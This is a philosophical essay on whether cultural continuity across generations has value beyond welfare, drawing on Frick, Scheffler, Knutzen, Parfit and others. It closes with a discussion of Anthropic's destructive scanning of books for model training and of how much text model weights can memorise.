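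A more direct approach applies the argument to cultures, since Frick thinks they also have final value. Each Mayfly generation creates a culture worth cherishing, which is lost when that generation dies. On this approach, Mayfly is worse because so many cultures are lost.

### Rhinoceroses, jazz and forests

Humanity cannot last for ever, if only because the stars will eventually go out. *On becoming extinct* (Lenman, 2002) asks whether it matters when the end comes, and answers that from an abstract, impersonal point of view it does not. We may think it good that the world contains rhinoceroses, but it doesn't follow that the world is better if it contains them for longer. Similarly, someone can be glad that jazz exists without thinking that it should go on for as long as possible. If what matters is that a valuable kind of thing exists at some time, it need not exist for long.

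Frick can reply that the reason to sustain a valuable thing does not apply equally to all times. A conservationist today has reason to stop the Javan rhinoceros from dying out next year. She has no comparable reason to wish that it had evolved a little earlier, even if that would have added as much time to the species' existence. Her reason comes from living at the same time as the animals, when their survival is at stake, and an impersonal count of how long rhinoceroses exist leaves this out.

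Ordinary judgements about rarity seem to support Frick here. In *Rarity and Endangerment*, Maria, a zoo visitor, finds a rhinoceros wonderful, and comes to think it precious as well when the keeper tells her it is one of the last Javan rhinos. Her judgement changes because so few are alive now, even though a very large number may have lived over time.

A second reply to the jazz example is that the reason concerns a particular thing. Suppose jazz dies out tonight, and in the year 2500 people who have never heard of it invent music that sounds exactly the same. A saxophonist who wants jazz to continue would take only slight comfort in this, because she cares about a tradition in which players have learned from each other since jazz began in New Orleans. She can care about that tradition without wanting there to be more bands.

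These replies narrow the disagreement without ending it. Lenman accepts that people may reasonably care about having successors, because they want someone to think about them and their work after they are gone. He regards this as a local and personal concern that can be central to a good life. Frick's reason is meant to apply to everyone who recognizes the value of humanity. The two would differ about a hermit who has no children and no wish to be remembered. Lenman seems to leave the hermit with little reason to mind if humanity ended soon after his death, whereas Frick would say he has the same reason as everyone else.

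Finneron-Burns raises a difficulty within Frick's own argument. Frick says that we can respond properly to a thing's value without wanting more instances of it. Since there is only one humanity, this makes better sense as a remark about individual humans. But if we can fully respect the value of humans without creating more of them, we can do so while the species dies out. Frick told her that he does not intend this.

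The problem, she thinks, is that humans, unlike the Sphinx, die. Humanity is more like a forest. Someone who wants a forest to last need not want more forests, but does have to plant new trees in it, because every tree will die. Likewise, no one can prolong humanity without creating people. This raises the awkward question of how many people are enough, since a man and a woman who can barely feed themselves hardly seem to count as humanity's survival.

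I think Frick could accept most of this. It does refute the idea that valuing humanity never calls for new people. But the forester's reason to plant comes from the forest, and ends once there are enough trees to sustain the forest. So sustaining humanity still differs from multiplying happy lives, even if nobody can say exactly how many people are enough.

The forest is also a better model for culture than the Sphinx. In England, an ancient woodland is land that has been wooded continuously since 1600, although few of the trees are that old. If someone fells every tree and plants new ones a century later, the land has a wood again, but not the ancient one, because many of the plants and fungi that depended on the old wood will have gone. Mayfly is like a plot that someone clears and replants twenty times. Because the people who know a practice die, it survives only if others learn it. In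 Fresh Start, the old culture could have lived on elsewhere whether or not the colonists learned it. But in Mayfly everyone dies before the next generation is born, so a culture ends if nobody younger learns it.

### Weighing humanity against the lives in it

If humanity or its culture has value beyond the lives of individual people, that value should be able to conflict with their welfare. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues that Frick and others who believe in this additional value cannot explain how to settle such conflicts. He prefers the view that the value of humanity's future is just the total welfare of the people in it.

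Fanciullo starts with a future in which people go on being born indefinitely, with lives that are all barely worth living. Presumably everyone would rate this above extinction. He then considers a future in which the lives are all barely *not* worth living, which he expects even Frick to rate below extinction. A long series of futures connects the two, each differing from the last only in that one more life is just bad instead of just good. At some point in the series, continuing must stop being better than extinction.

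As a simple example, suppose the future contains a million lives, each worth either plus one or minus one, and extinction counts as zero. If only welfare matters, the future is better than extinction as long as good lives outnumber bad ones. If humanity's survival is worth an additional 1,000, the future remains better until bad lives outnumber good ones by 1,000, which happens when only 499,500 lives are good.

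Fanciullo asks where the 1,000 comes from. A defender might say that humanity's survival loses its final value as soon as total welfare becomes negative. That cutoff would be principled, and it fits Frick's remark about lives that are not worth living. But the additional value could then change the verdict only when good and bad lives exactly balance. Fanciullo says this makes it no larger than the difference between one person's life being barely worth living and barely not worth living. If the value is larger, its defender has to explain why it is worth 1,000 and not 900, and Fanciullo sees no principled way to do so.

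A third option borrows an idea from Parfit. It seems that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but they were not exactly equal either, because one more good paper by Einstein would not have put him ahead. Parfit called such things imprecisely equal. Perhaps the futures with slightly negative welfare are imprecisely equal to extinction, and there is no need to rank them. Fanciullo grants that this is coherent, but replies that the last future in the series is plainly worse than extinction, so there must be a first one that is worse, and any choice of where to place it looks arbitrary too.

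Fanciullo admits that there could be a fact about where the line falls even if nobody can discover it, and that he has not shown the views he criticizes to be false. He thinks we should be suspicious of them because his own view gives a clear answer every time. But it does so partly because the example stipulates how good each life is. Outside the example, someone has to decide how much friendship makes up for how much pain, and at what point a hard life stops being worth living. I doubt that anyone can do that more precisely than Frick could specify the value of humanity.

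The argument does expose a limit of the test in this section. A comparison with welfare held fixed can reveal that a person values continuity, but not how much of anyone's happiness she would give up for it. If Inheritance and Mayfly start with equal welfare and the lives in Inheritance are then made slightly worse, one at a time, someone who preferred Inheritance at the start should presumably change her mind at some point. That could happen after one life or after a billion, and her answer to the original comparison would be the same.

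### Can a curve represent continuity?

Frick's view has consequences for the trajectory of civilization, meaning the path it takes over the long run. On a view like his, people should steer partly by what they already have that is worth sustaining, and accept that some other path might contain more value. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, offers a different way to compare such paths. He draws history as a curve. Its height at each moment, v(t), is the value of humanity at that moment, and the area under it is the total value:

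V = ∫ v(t) dt, from the present to humanity's end at time τ.

A classical utilitarian would set the height at happiness minus suffering. Ord also allows other theories of value, including ones that count art, knowledge or the environment. He requires only that value be, roughly, something one can add up, and that each contribution to it belong to a particular time.

Within these limits, Ord's curve can account for the value of conservation. Ord calls a permanent upward shift of the curve a gain, and saving a species, an ecosystem or a work of art counts as one if its value is proportional to how long it lasts. If a painting contributes 2 units of value a year and rescuing it from a fire lets it survive another 500 years, the rescue is worth 1,000 units. Ord notes that many apparent gains are only temporary, because someone else would have made the same discovery later. Rescuing an irreplaceable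 thing from permanent destruction can avoid this problem.

But suppose that after 250 years someone replaces the painting with a different one that also contributes 2 units a year. The curve's height and the area under it stay the same. Frick's reason concerns a particular thing, so on his view something may have gone wrong that the curve does not show. The curve also does not show the difference between lengthening the rhinoceros's future and lengthening its past. Ord measures only from the present onwards, but if we extended the curve backwards, an extra century of rhinoceroses would add the same area at either end.

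Raising the curve for whatever already exists would not solve this problem, because the bonus would pass to the second painting, as it did from culture A to culture B. There would have to be a separate curve for each date from which people judge, and two of these curves might rank the same pair of futures in opposite orders. Ord's single curve is useful because it does not depend on when people judge. He also says that the framework covers only considerations of value, not other parts of morality such as unbreakable rules. Frick's reason doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it derives from the value of a thing but isn't a reason to bring about more value.

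Mayfly raises a separate problem. Each of its generations matches its counterpart in Inheritance in welfare and new achievement, so if only those determine the height of the curve, the two histories have the same area under it. The natural remedy is to give each generation in Inheritance some extra height for having learned from the last. Someone who knew the whole of history could draw that curve and measure its area. But the height for the year 2500 would then depend on who taught whom in 2400, which conflicts with Ord's requirement that value be separable across time, at least if that means we can assess what happens at one time without looking at others.

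The conflict matters in practice because Ord's calculations rely on moving pieces of the curve. To value a one-year advance in progress, for example, he slides the future to the left, so that humanity skips the first year and reaches everything after it sooner. This works only if the later pieces keep their heights. If their value depends partly on what came before them, skipping a piece may lower the value of everything that follows. In the extreme case, cutting one generation of teachers out of Inheritance would make every later generation lose its connection with the past.

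Ord mentions that Nick Bostrom and Nick Beckstead have suggested another way to draw a trajectory. They treat civilization's condition at any time as a point in a space with many dimensions, such as technology, coordination and wisdom, and history as the path that point traces. If we added dimensions for languages and arts, the path would show what a civilization kept and whether it changed in small steps or in one jump. That is much closer to what a conservationist wants to know, but it still wouldn't show whether people learned anything from their predecessors. Successive Mayfly generations might by chance invent nearly the same culture, and their path would then look almost as smooth as Inheritance's.

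### How much change continuity allows

No culture passes on everything it has. Suppose each generation keeps 90 per cent of what it received and replaces the rest with things of its own. If the losses fall evenly on old and new material, the share of the original left after n generations is 0.9ⁿ. That share drops below half in the seventh generation. After twenty generations, or five to six centuries, it is about 12 per cent.

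How much of a culture survives depends heavily on which tenth of it each generation drops. Imagine that half of the culture is a core that everyone learns, such as scripture or basic arithmetic, and that all the losses come from the other half. Each generation still keeps 90 per cent of what it received, but the core survives intact, and after twenty generations a little over half of the original is left. Knowing how fast a culture changes therefore doesn't help much in predicting how much of an early version will survive.

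In one history, each generation loses some of the culture it inherits, and after twenty generations 12 per cent of the original remains. In another, a single generation passes on only 12 per cent of its culture and nothing is lost before or after, so the same share of the original survives. Is one history better than the other?

Gradual loss and a sudden break may differ in value simply because the original culture lasts longer in one than in the other. We can measure this by giving each generation one point if the whole original culture survives in it, half a point if half does, and so on. Over twenty generations, steady loss scores 7.9, a break at the first handover scores 2.4, and a break at the last scores 19.1. A late break is therefore better than gradual loss on a view like the one behind Ord's gains, where value is proportional to how long things last. To find out whether the manner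 of change matters in itself, we should compare steady loss with a break that scores about the same, such as one just after the sixth generation, which scores 7.7.

With the amounts matched, some people will still prefer the gradual history, as Hume would have in matters of government. He thought every human institution must have some innovations, and he was glad when they tended towards reason, liberty and justice, but he expected violent ones to do more harm than good. His reasons are mostly about disorder and danger, which would lower welfare, so they do not apply here. He even conceded that the violent changes under Henry VIII and Charles I had turned out well.

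Parfit's work on personal identity suggests a reason that does not depend on welfare. In *Reasons and Persons*, he distinguishes two relations between a person's earlier and later selves. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as a memory or an intention, and comes in degrees. Continuity is a chain of strong connections from each day to the next. An old man may remember almost nothing of being five and still be continuous with the boy, because there was no day on which most of his mind changed.

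The same distinction applies to cultures. Parfit counted a connection as strong if at least half the usual links hold. By that standard, generations up to six apart are strongly connected in the gradual history. The first and the twentieth are only weakly connected, but an unbroken chain of strong connections joins them. In the history with a sudden break, only 12 per cent of the links hold between the generations on either side of the break, so the chain is broken. The same share of the original culture can therefore survive in both histories, even though only the gradual one has an unbroken chain.

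This explains why the sudden break seems worse, but the chain may not deserve so much weight. Parfit did not believe that only the chain matters. A Roman who cared about Latin poetry might be indifferent to whether his descendants lost it gradually or all at once. The threshold of one half is also just a convenience, since nothing important seems to change when a generation keeps 49 per cent instead of 51.

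The speed of a change is a poor guide to whether people have passed on what they knew. In 1928 Turkey replaced the Arabic script with a Latin one within months, and a campaign to purge the vocabulary followed. The language changed so much that editors have since had to translate a speech Atatürk gave in 1927 into present-day Turkish. Yet people who had learned to read in the old script taught children in the new one, and nobody thinks the Turks started their culture again. The ability to read Egyptian hieroglyphs, by contrast, dwindled over centuries and was lost completely when the last person who had it died without a pupil.

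Gradual change may also leave more room for judgement. In the gradual history, all twenty generations have a say in what to drop, whereas in the other a single generation drops 88 per cent on behalf of everyone who comes later. Hume may have had a similar thought about authority when he wrote that no individual is "entitled" to make violent innovations. But this favours gradual change only if people use their judgement. A generation that gives up a whole script after a long public argument has exercised judgement, unlike one that lets a tenth of its songs disappear because nobody was paying attention.

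Suppose finally that one Mayfly generation happens to invent a culture that overlaps by 90 per cent with that of the previous generation, which it has never heard of. Elsewhere, the survivors of a disaster teach their children the 12 per cent of their culture that they remember. The first case is far better if what matters is how much of the old culture exists, but only the second is cultural continuity, because only there has anyone learned from the people who came before. The amount still matters when there is continuity. If the survivors remembered only a single lullaby, the connection with the past would be genuine, but few people who valued the old culture would think much of it had been saved.

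## The last generation and the projects it leaves unfinished

Unlike the people of Mayfly, who cannot miss predecessors they have never heard of, people who expected to have no successors would know what they were losing. P. D. James imagined such people in her novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, but everyone knows that humanity will end when the youngest people have grown old and died.

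Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, uses this infertility scenario to find out how much we rely on other people living after us. He first imagines a more violent case, in which you live a normal life but an asteroid destroys the earth thirty days after your death. Most people would find this horrifying, partly because their children and friends would be killed. In the infertility scenario everyone can live out a normal life, so any remaining horror must have another source.

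Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that people in this situation would lose confidence in the value of many things they do, see less reason to do them and care less about them. Cancer research is an obvious example, because a cure may be decades away and most of its benefits would go to people not yet born. Novelists who hope for later readers would have few. People who keep up a tradition, or work for the survival of a nation, would know they were going to fail.

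Scheffler also suspects that people would get less from pleasures that have nothing to do with the future. James's characters lose interest even in sex, and the government opens pornography shops to revive it. A good meal or *The Catcher in the Rye* might be less rewarding too. We think of such pleasures as parts of a whole human life, and he suggests that we tacitly think of that life as part of a chain of generations. But some things would matter as much as before. People would still want severe pain to stop, and most would probably still value their friends.

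One could object that the last generation would despair for selfish reasons, since nobody would look after them in old age. Scheffler replies by imagining that robots would care for them, and still finds it incredible that they would face the end calmly. Their despair might also come from the shock of a disappointed expectation. He doubts that growing up knowing they were the last generation would help, because people might then lack confidence in their activities from the start. These are guesses about psychology, as he admits, but the central one is plausible, since few people would begin a fifty-year research programme if humanity had forty years left.

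### From losing heart to having reasons

People might lose heart without having good reason to. To test whether we think the last generation would have good reason, Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being who offers either to make them fertile again or to give them all a drug that makes them falsely believe that others will live after them. He expects us to think the drug much worse. It would make cancer research seem worthwhile again without making it so. If he is right, we think the value of much of what we do depends on later people actually existing, not just on our expecting them to.

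This belief could still be false. Scheffler finds it hard to see how the search for a cancer cure could keep its value in an infertile world, but he is less certain about scholarship. A historian who gives up his research on Bulgarian military history may be making a mistake, or he may have discovered that its value always depended on its place in a continuing human history.

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, develops these ideas into several reasons for wanting the chain of generations to continue. We have an interest in later people existing, because much of what we do would be worth less without them. We also love humanity, and want the sciences, songs and customs that we value to last. There is also a kind of reciprocity, since later people depend on us for their existence and we depend on them for the value of our activities. These reasons come from attachments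 people already have, and from the disposition to preserve valued things that also underlies Scheffler's attitudinal conservatism, rather than from a duty to bring about as much good as possible.

Hilary Greaves, who reviewed the book, is puzzled by Scheffler's appeal to our interests. If he means that future people make one's own life more valuable, she finds it seemingly grotesque to give that benefit much weight when the happiness of quadrillions is at stake. Scheffler denies that he means this, and says we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that the appeal to interest then doesn't seem to provide an independent reason.

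### Successors who learn nothing

The infertility scenario changes more than cultural continuity. It also has fewer people than a fertile world, makes those people miserable, and ends the human species. We can separate the end of the species from the end of its culture by adding a store of frozen embryos. A century after the last adult dies, machines bring the embryos to term and raise the children. In one version, the machines teach the children what the last generation knew. In the other, the machines teach the children nothing, as in Fresh Start.

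Humanity survives in both versions, and Scheffler would expect that to be some comfort. He thinks the survival of human beings matters to us even though we know their values will change in ways we may not welcome. But if the children learn nothing, no patient will benefit from the last generation's research, no one will read its novels, and its traditions will still end. These activities regain their point only if the last generation has successors who receive what it leaves.

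Suppose the last generation never learns whether the machines will teach the children, and keeps working cheerfully in the hope that they will. Its members feel the same either way. But on some theories of welfare, a person is better off if her main aims succeed, even after her death. A welfarist who accepts such a theory can prefer that the machines teach the children because this is better for the last generation, without giving continuity any value of its own.

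The value may also belong to the work rather than the worker. If Scheffler is right, continuity could add value to an earlier culture because of what later people do with it, and not only to a later culture because of its ancestry or to a history as a whole. A half-built cathedral may be worth more if someone finishes it, just as Diana's dress is worth more because of who wore it.

Later generations cannot be the only source of this value, because some generation will be the last. Suppose an activity is worthwhile only if the next generation carries it on and it is worthwhile for them too. Then the last generation's activity is worthless, which makes the previous generation's worthless, and so on back to ours.

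To avoid this result, some of the value of each generation's work has to come from something other than the next generation's work. Suppose each generation's work is worth 1 on its own, plus half of what the next generation's work is worth. The last generation's work is then worth 1, the previous generation's 1.5, and the one before that 1.75. Ten generations before the end, the value is within a thousandth of 2, which it can never exceed. This would explain why the thought of a world without children appals people, although few lose heart because the sun will die one day.

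The last generation may want its own work to be worth doing. That desire would explain most of the reactions Scheffler predicts, without assuming that a history is better for being continuous. His scenario is therefore good evidence that people rely on successors, but much weaker evidence that continuity has final value apart from what it adds to present lives and activities.

### A story that stops too soon

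Other philosophers have tried to explain why an early end would be bad without relying on how the last people would feel. Jonathan Bennett did not think the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them, but he still wanted humanity to go on. In 1978 he wrote that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because it was exciting and some of its long-term endeavours were incomplete. He considered this a personal preference, but Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, looks for a reason behind it that other people could share.

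The projects Knutzen has in mind are already under way, involve many people, and have a goal that is worth reaching. He calls such projects telic. His main example is science, whose goal is a systematic understanding of nature. We may never reach it, but we can get closer. Art does not qualify, because nothing would count as finishing it. (Picasso is supposed to have said after visiting the Lascaux cave that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years.)

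Art can have what Knutzen calls perpetuation-value, the value of keeping a good thing going. Only a project with a goal can have progress-value, which comes from getting closer to the goal or reaching it. He thinks Scheffler's view is mostly about perpetuation. If each generation wants only for the things it values to last, it has no particular reason to mind if culture never changes again.

Knutzen also excludes moral goals such as fairness. We should make sure that future people have enough to eat, but that isn't a reason for there to be future people. But if we want someone to discover one day if other planets have intelligent inhabitants, that might give us a reason to want future people.

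He explains the value of finishing these projects by extending an idea about individual lives. According to Susan Wolf, a life has meaning when the person living it is actively engaged in worthwhile projects they care about. Knutzen thinks a future can be meaningful in a similar way, which Masny (2025) calls collective meaningfulness in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*. A history has this kind of meaning when people make progress together on valuable projects, and it is more than the sum of the meaning in their separate lives. Knutzen imagines people a million years from now, when no further significant cultural development is possible. They still make friends, create art and contemplate quantum physics, so their lives may be full of meaning even though their history no longer progresses.

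Knutzen separates this value from welfare by supposing that scientific progress makes nobody better off. He still finds it meaningful that later people might discover a single theory of all the physical forces. He also compares a long future in which culture barely develops with a shorter one in which it reaches its full potential. If people are equally well off on average, the long future contains more welfare, but the short one seems more meaningful. A critic may find cultural progress that adds no welfare as pointless as arranging people with lamps into a beautiful pattern that nobody will ever see. Knutzen has some sympathy with this worry, but he thinks that someone who calls all culture pointless unless it adds to welfare is just restating welfarism, and that science, unlike the pattern, is something people can value and take part in.

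His test holds welfare fixed but not achievement, so the future with the unified theory may seem better only because it contains a great discovery. To learn whether it matters that people finish what others began, we should let physicists find the theory in both Inheritance and Fresh Start.

Knutzen compares a long project to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which the early runners share the victory although they never see the finish. By this comparison, the physicists in Fresh Start have not finished our project, because they never took the baton from us, and a team does not win when a stranger later runs the same course. But Knutzen also thinks it would be narcissistic to care mainly about our own contribution. If the important thing is that human beings come to understand nature, they understand it just as well in Fresh Start. His view favours Inheritance only if sharing in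 the victory matters in addition to reaching the goal.

### Does the work have to be ours?

Masny argues that if a history's meaning worked the way Wolf thinks meaning works in a person's life, continuity would matter less than Knutzen supposes. He doesn't dispute that a history can be meaningful.

Wolf counts creating art and improving people's lives among the most meaningful projects, along with adding to knowledge. Architecture will not be complete when builders finish the Sagrada Família in Barcelona, which they began over 140 years ago. The abolition of slavery is never finished either, because people have to keep enforcing it. So, unlike Knutzen's reasons, reasons based on meaning need not run out when science is finished.

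Knutzen also accepts that if humanity had never taken up any telic projects, its extinction would not be bad in the way he describes. Masny disagrees. On Wolf's view, someone with an empty life has reason to find something worth doing, and parents have reason to introduce their children to worthwhile activities. By the same reasoning, a humanity that had never taken up any projects would have reason to survive so that it could start some.

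Knutzen can accept much of this, because he offers only a partial explanation of why extinction would be bad. He could add that abandoning a project differs from never starting one. Someone who has written half a novel and someone who has written nothing may have equally good reasons to write, but if neither does, only the first leaves something unfinished. Masny's argument shows that we can value a meaningful future without appealing to this difference, but not that the difference is unimportant.

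Masny's remaining objection is more troublesome for continuity. Knutzen complains that those who want to maximize welfare would prefer one generation to a trillion if total welfare were higher. Masny replies that the same is true of meaning. Suppose billions of people complete science in fifty years. In another history, the same number do it with equal dedication over five thousand years, with fewer working at any one time. He thinks the two histories are plausibly equal in meaning.

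If he is right, passing work from one generation to the next is only a way for people with short lives to finish long projects. One brilliant Mayfly generation that completed science by itself would have done equally well. Masny allows that many small steps might be better than one leap. But this would be a preference for spreading progress evenly, just as someone who cares only about welfare could prefer to spread happiness evenly. A defender of continuity would have to claim that learning from the dead adds something that working with the living does not, and an analogy with individual lives does not obviously support that claim.

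### What we owe to people who made sacrifices

One possible difference is that the dead may have made sacrifices for us. Kaczmarek and Beard (2019) argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that if everybody agreed to let humanity die out, they would wrong the earlier people who gave up life, limb or livelihood for the good of posterity. This matters on moral views that hold an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone, because an extinction everybody agreed to might otherwise seem to wrong no one.

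The main example in Kaczmarek and Beard's *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* is a liver transplant. Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, although it will shorten his life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. They conclude that Jeff has wronged Michael. More generally, suppose someone makes a great sacrifice that she had no duty to make, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good. In their view, that person wrongs her if he then fails to promote the good.

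Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that it is unclear what realizing the benefits of a sacrifice involves. She also doubts that wasting a sacrifice betrays anyone's trust, since trust requires an agreement and we have none with our ancestors. If you give your neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will save it for their children's education, she does not think they betray you by spending it on a new kitchen.

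Kaczmarek and Beard think the neighbours have wronged you, though perhaps with adequate justification. In their view, you trusted the neighbours to respond to moral reasons, and that kind of trust doesn't require an agreement. Nor do they need to say exactly when a sacrifice has proved worthwhile, because it can always become more or less so. How much we owe depends partly on how much we would have to give up, and nobody has to make a greater sacrifice than the original one.

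Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes people can benefit from coming into existence. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that it does, but think most of us assume this too. Many people alive today would never have been born if there had been a nuclear war in the 1960s, so they are not better off than they would otherwise have been. Yet they are grateful to Vasili Arkhipov, who helped prevent one.

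This argument is about extinction, but we can adapt it to continuity by changing Jeff's story. Suppose that, on a whim, he has Michael's gift replaced with an artificial liver and lives just as long as he would have otherwise. His welfare is unaffected, but Michael has given up ten years for nothing. Many people would still think that Jeff has treated Michael badly.

Something similar could be true of Fresh Start. From the 1860s until 1904, the Russian Empire banned Lithuanian books in the Latin alphabet. Smugglers carried them over the border, and the authorities sent some smugglers to Siberia. If someone later raised the colonists of Fresh Start without any knowledge of earlier languages, for no good reason, the smugglers might have a complaint, no matter how well the colonists lived.

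This gives us a limited reason to prefer Inheritance when welfare and achievement are held fixed. It does not cover songs that people made up for fun, since nobody gave up anything for them. Kaczmarek and Beard also hold that the wrong lies in wasting the sacrifice, not in ignoring the dead person's wishes, so we need not keep Lithuanian just because the smugglers wanted us to. Finally, the reason is a duty to particular people, and a duty to the smugglers does not by itself make a history that includes Lithuanian better than one without it.

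### Whether the dead can be wronged

The smugglers are dead, and it may be impossible to wrong people who no longer exist. Epicurus thought death was nothing to us, because when it comes we are not there. If the dead cannot suffer from what we do, perhaps they cannot have a complaint about it either.

In a well-known 1984 reply, the philosopher George Pitcher argued that posthumous events can harm the person who was once alive. This doesn't require changing the past. When Napoleon became emperor in 1804, it became true that his mother had given birth to a future emperor in 1769, though nothing about the birth changed. Similarly, Jeff's drinking makes it true that Michael gave up ten years to give Jeff four months, whether or not Michael lives to see it.

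A sceptic can accept that this is true of Michael but deny that it is bad for him if he never finds out. This denial is most plausible if only experiences can be good or bad for a person. But we can wrong people without affecting their experiences. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs her even if she never learns of it, and most people would say the same of someone who breaks a promise to a dying friend. It would be odd if the promise stopped mattering when the friend died.

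Even if the sceptic is right, the argument still applies to sacrifices by people now living. A woman who turned down better jobs to teach a small language can herself complain if her town closes the school for no good reason. Because generations overlap, someone alive will usually be able to make such a complaint. If each generation carried on the practice its living teachers had sacrificed so much to pass on, the practice could last for centuries without anyone owing anything to the dead. This reasoning does not apply in Mayfly, where generations never overlap.

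### Who has to finish the work

If we owe it to earlier people to continue their work, or simply want it to go on, we need to decide what would count as continuing it. Imagine an elderly scholar who has spent her life on Linear A, an undeciphered script from Bronze Age Crete. She can leave her notes to a company that would decipher it within a year but has no interest in what is written on the tablets, to a student who loves the subject and might need thirty years, or to her grandson, who would finish the job out of duty as her heir.

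Her choice depends on whether she demands that someone finish the work, that someone who cares about it finish it, or that her own descendants finish it. For a cancer cure, the first is usually enough, because patients recover no matter who discovers it. Knutzen asks for slightly more. He wants human beings to reach the goal, but says only that enough of them may have to find the work meaningful. If collective meaning works as Wolf's account suggests, caring is essential, and a solution from the indifferent company would add little. An AI system may therefore have to care about a problem, as well as solve it, to satisfy the scholar.

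The demand for descendants has a different source. Scheffler notes that people want to feel at home in the future, so that it seems more like a party they had to leave early than a gathering of strangers. In a footnote, he asks whether what matters to us is the survival of human beings, of persons of any species, or of people who share our values. If we care only about our values, nonhuman persons who shared them might satisfy us just as well, and human beings who lacked them would not. He thinks most of us care about both human survival and our values. A new species might be some consolation, depending on its character and its historical relation to us, but he doubts that it would seem as good as our own survival.

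"Descendants" can also mean either people descended from us by birth or people who have learned from us. The scholar's work can continue only through someone who has learned from it, such as her student, who is no relation of hers but learned the problem from her. The people of Fresh Start are descendants of the first kind, so if they deciphered Linear A they would be starting afresh, even if the colonist who dug up a tablet longed to read it as much as the student does.

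## Books cut up and scanned to train a model

In 2024 the AI company Anthropic began buying printed books in bulk, scanning them to train its language model Claude, and throwing away the paper. No language or craft died out as a result, so the case concerns only what happens to a record when its form changes.

### What Anthropic did with the books

The best evidence is *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup's ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit that three authors brought in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". The company spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors stripped off the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them and discarded the paper. Anthropic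 kept a PDF of each book, with page images and searchable text, and compiled its own catalogue. It planned to store the files forever, but used only a fraction of the scanned books to train any one model.

Alsup gives no exact count. *Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026) reports that a scanning company that worked with Anthropic described a plan to convert between 500,000 and two million books in six months. The title is Anthropic's code name for the project. *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan* (Price, 2026) quotes an internal document, unsealed in January 2026, in which Anthropic said it did not want the work to become known.

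Alsup held that the scanning was fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. Anthropic had paid for each book and replaced it with a single digital copy, and there was no evidence that anyone outside the company had seen the copy. He held that training models on the books was also fair use, because the models used them to produce something new. He did not excuse the at least seven million copies that Anthropic had earlier downloaded from pirate sites.

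Anthropic's collection is a poor way to preserve books, for the same reasons that helped the company in court. Each scan replaced a paper copy, so the number of copies did not increase, and nobody outside the company could read the scans. Someone who wants a book to survive would want more copies and more readers. When Google scanned books from university libraries, the libraries kept the originals and could use the scans as backups and for readers with disabilities.

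### When a copy matters

In the summer of 2026 a story spread that AI companies were shredding the last copies of eighteenth-century books. SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026) found almost no verifiable source for it. An antiquarian bookseller in Haarlem did receive a request for 3,001 titles from an organization called 2077AI, and took it for spam. But academic publishers such as Elsevier and Routledge had released most of those titles in 2020 and 2021.

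BGR's *AI Companies Are Buying Rare Books Only To Destroy Them* reports that Anthropic has denied buying rare or antiquarian books to scan and destroy. Nobody outside the company can check whether its purchases included any last copies. The denial would not cover every scarce book, because dealers call a book rare when collectors will pay for it. A village history printed in 1974 may be down to its last few copies and still cost three pounds.

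Cutting up a mass-market paperback causes almost no loss. Booksellers have long torn the covers off unsold paperbacks, sent the covers back for a refund and pulped the rest. Libraries also discard books all the time, as Silicon Prairies' *Anthropic is “destructively scanning” millions of books. Should you care?* points out. Each copy is unique only as a physical object, and the text survives in thousands of others. The number of books Anthropic cut up is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone lost.

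Destroying a unique manuscript can lose information even if someone has copied its text perfectly. In the thirteenth century, a scribe scraped the writing off some old parchment and used it for a prayer book. The erased writing included the only surviving copy of Archimedes' *Method*, which scholars have since read with the help of special photography. If an earlier owner had copied out the prayers and thrown away the parchment, the *Method* would have been lost. A scan preserves only what its makers equipped it to record, so keeping the original may let scholars answer questions nobody has thought of yet.

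An ordinary copy can also become unique when someone writes in it. IBTimes UK's *AI Companies Accused of Destroying Rare Books* reports that critics fear scanning will lose features such as handwritten notes and ownership inscriptions. Fermat wrote his famous claim about sums of powers in the margin of a printed edition of Diophantus. That copy has disappeared, and we know the note only because his son published it. No one can now examine the handwriting to find out when Fermat wrote it.

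The more companies cut up books to scan them, the more copies of a title must exist for it to survive in print. A single company that wants every book in the world needs one copy of each, so it endangers only the books with one copy left. But Alsup's reasoning depended on Anthropic keeping its scans to itself, so each company that follows its example has to buy and cut up its own copy. Five such companies could destroy every copy of any title with five or fewer left, and the text would then survive only in their private scans.

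The librarian Goldin (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This*. She argues that outsiders cannot verify a system's output about a book if the system holds the only surviving copy and they cannot consult it. She also says that no record shows which titles Anthropic took. This is overstated, because the company made a catalogue, but a private catalogue is little help to a librarian. While the scans stay closed, they are about as useful to the public as the archive buried under Fresh Start was to the colonists, although Anthropic could open its archive whenever the law allowed. As a first step, Anthropic could publish the catalogue at little cost, so that libraries could find out which titles had become scarce without anyone releasing the text.

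### What the weights keep

Suppose the scans disappeared too, and only Claude was left. A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the words that come next in the training text more probable. Nobody stores the text itself in the model, so we can find out whether the model still contains a book only by trying to get the model to reproduce it.

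A large language model doesn't have room to store all the text it is trained on. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that models of a common type can store about 3.6 bits per weight. They worked with fairly small models, but if the figure holds for a model with 70 billion weights, that model can store about 31 gigabytes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B, which is that size, on some 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or very roughly 60,000 gigabytes of text. Even compressed to an eighth of its size, that text would take up over two hundred times the space the model has.

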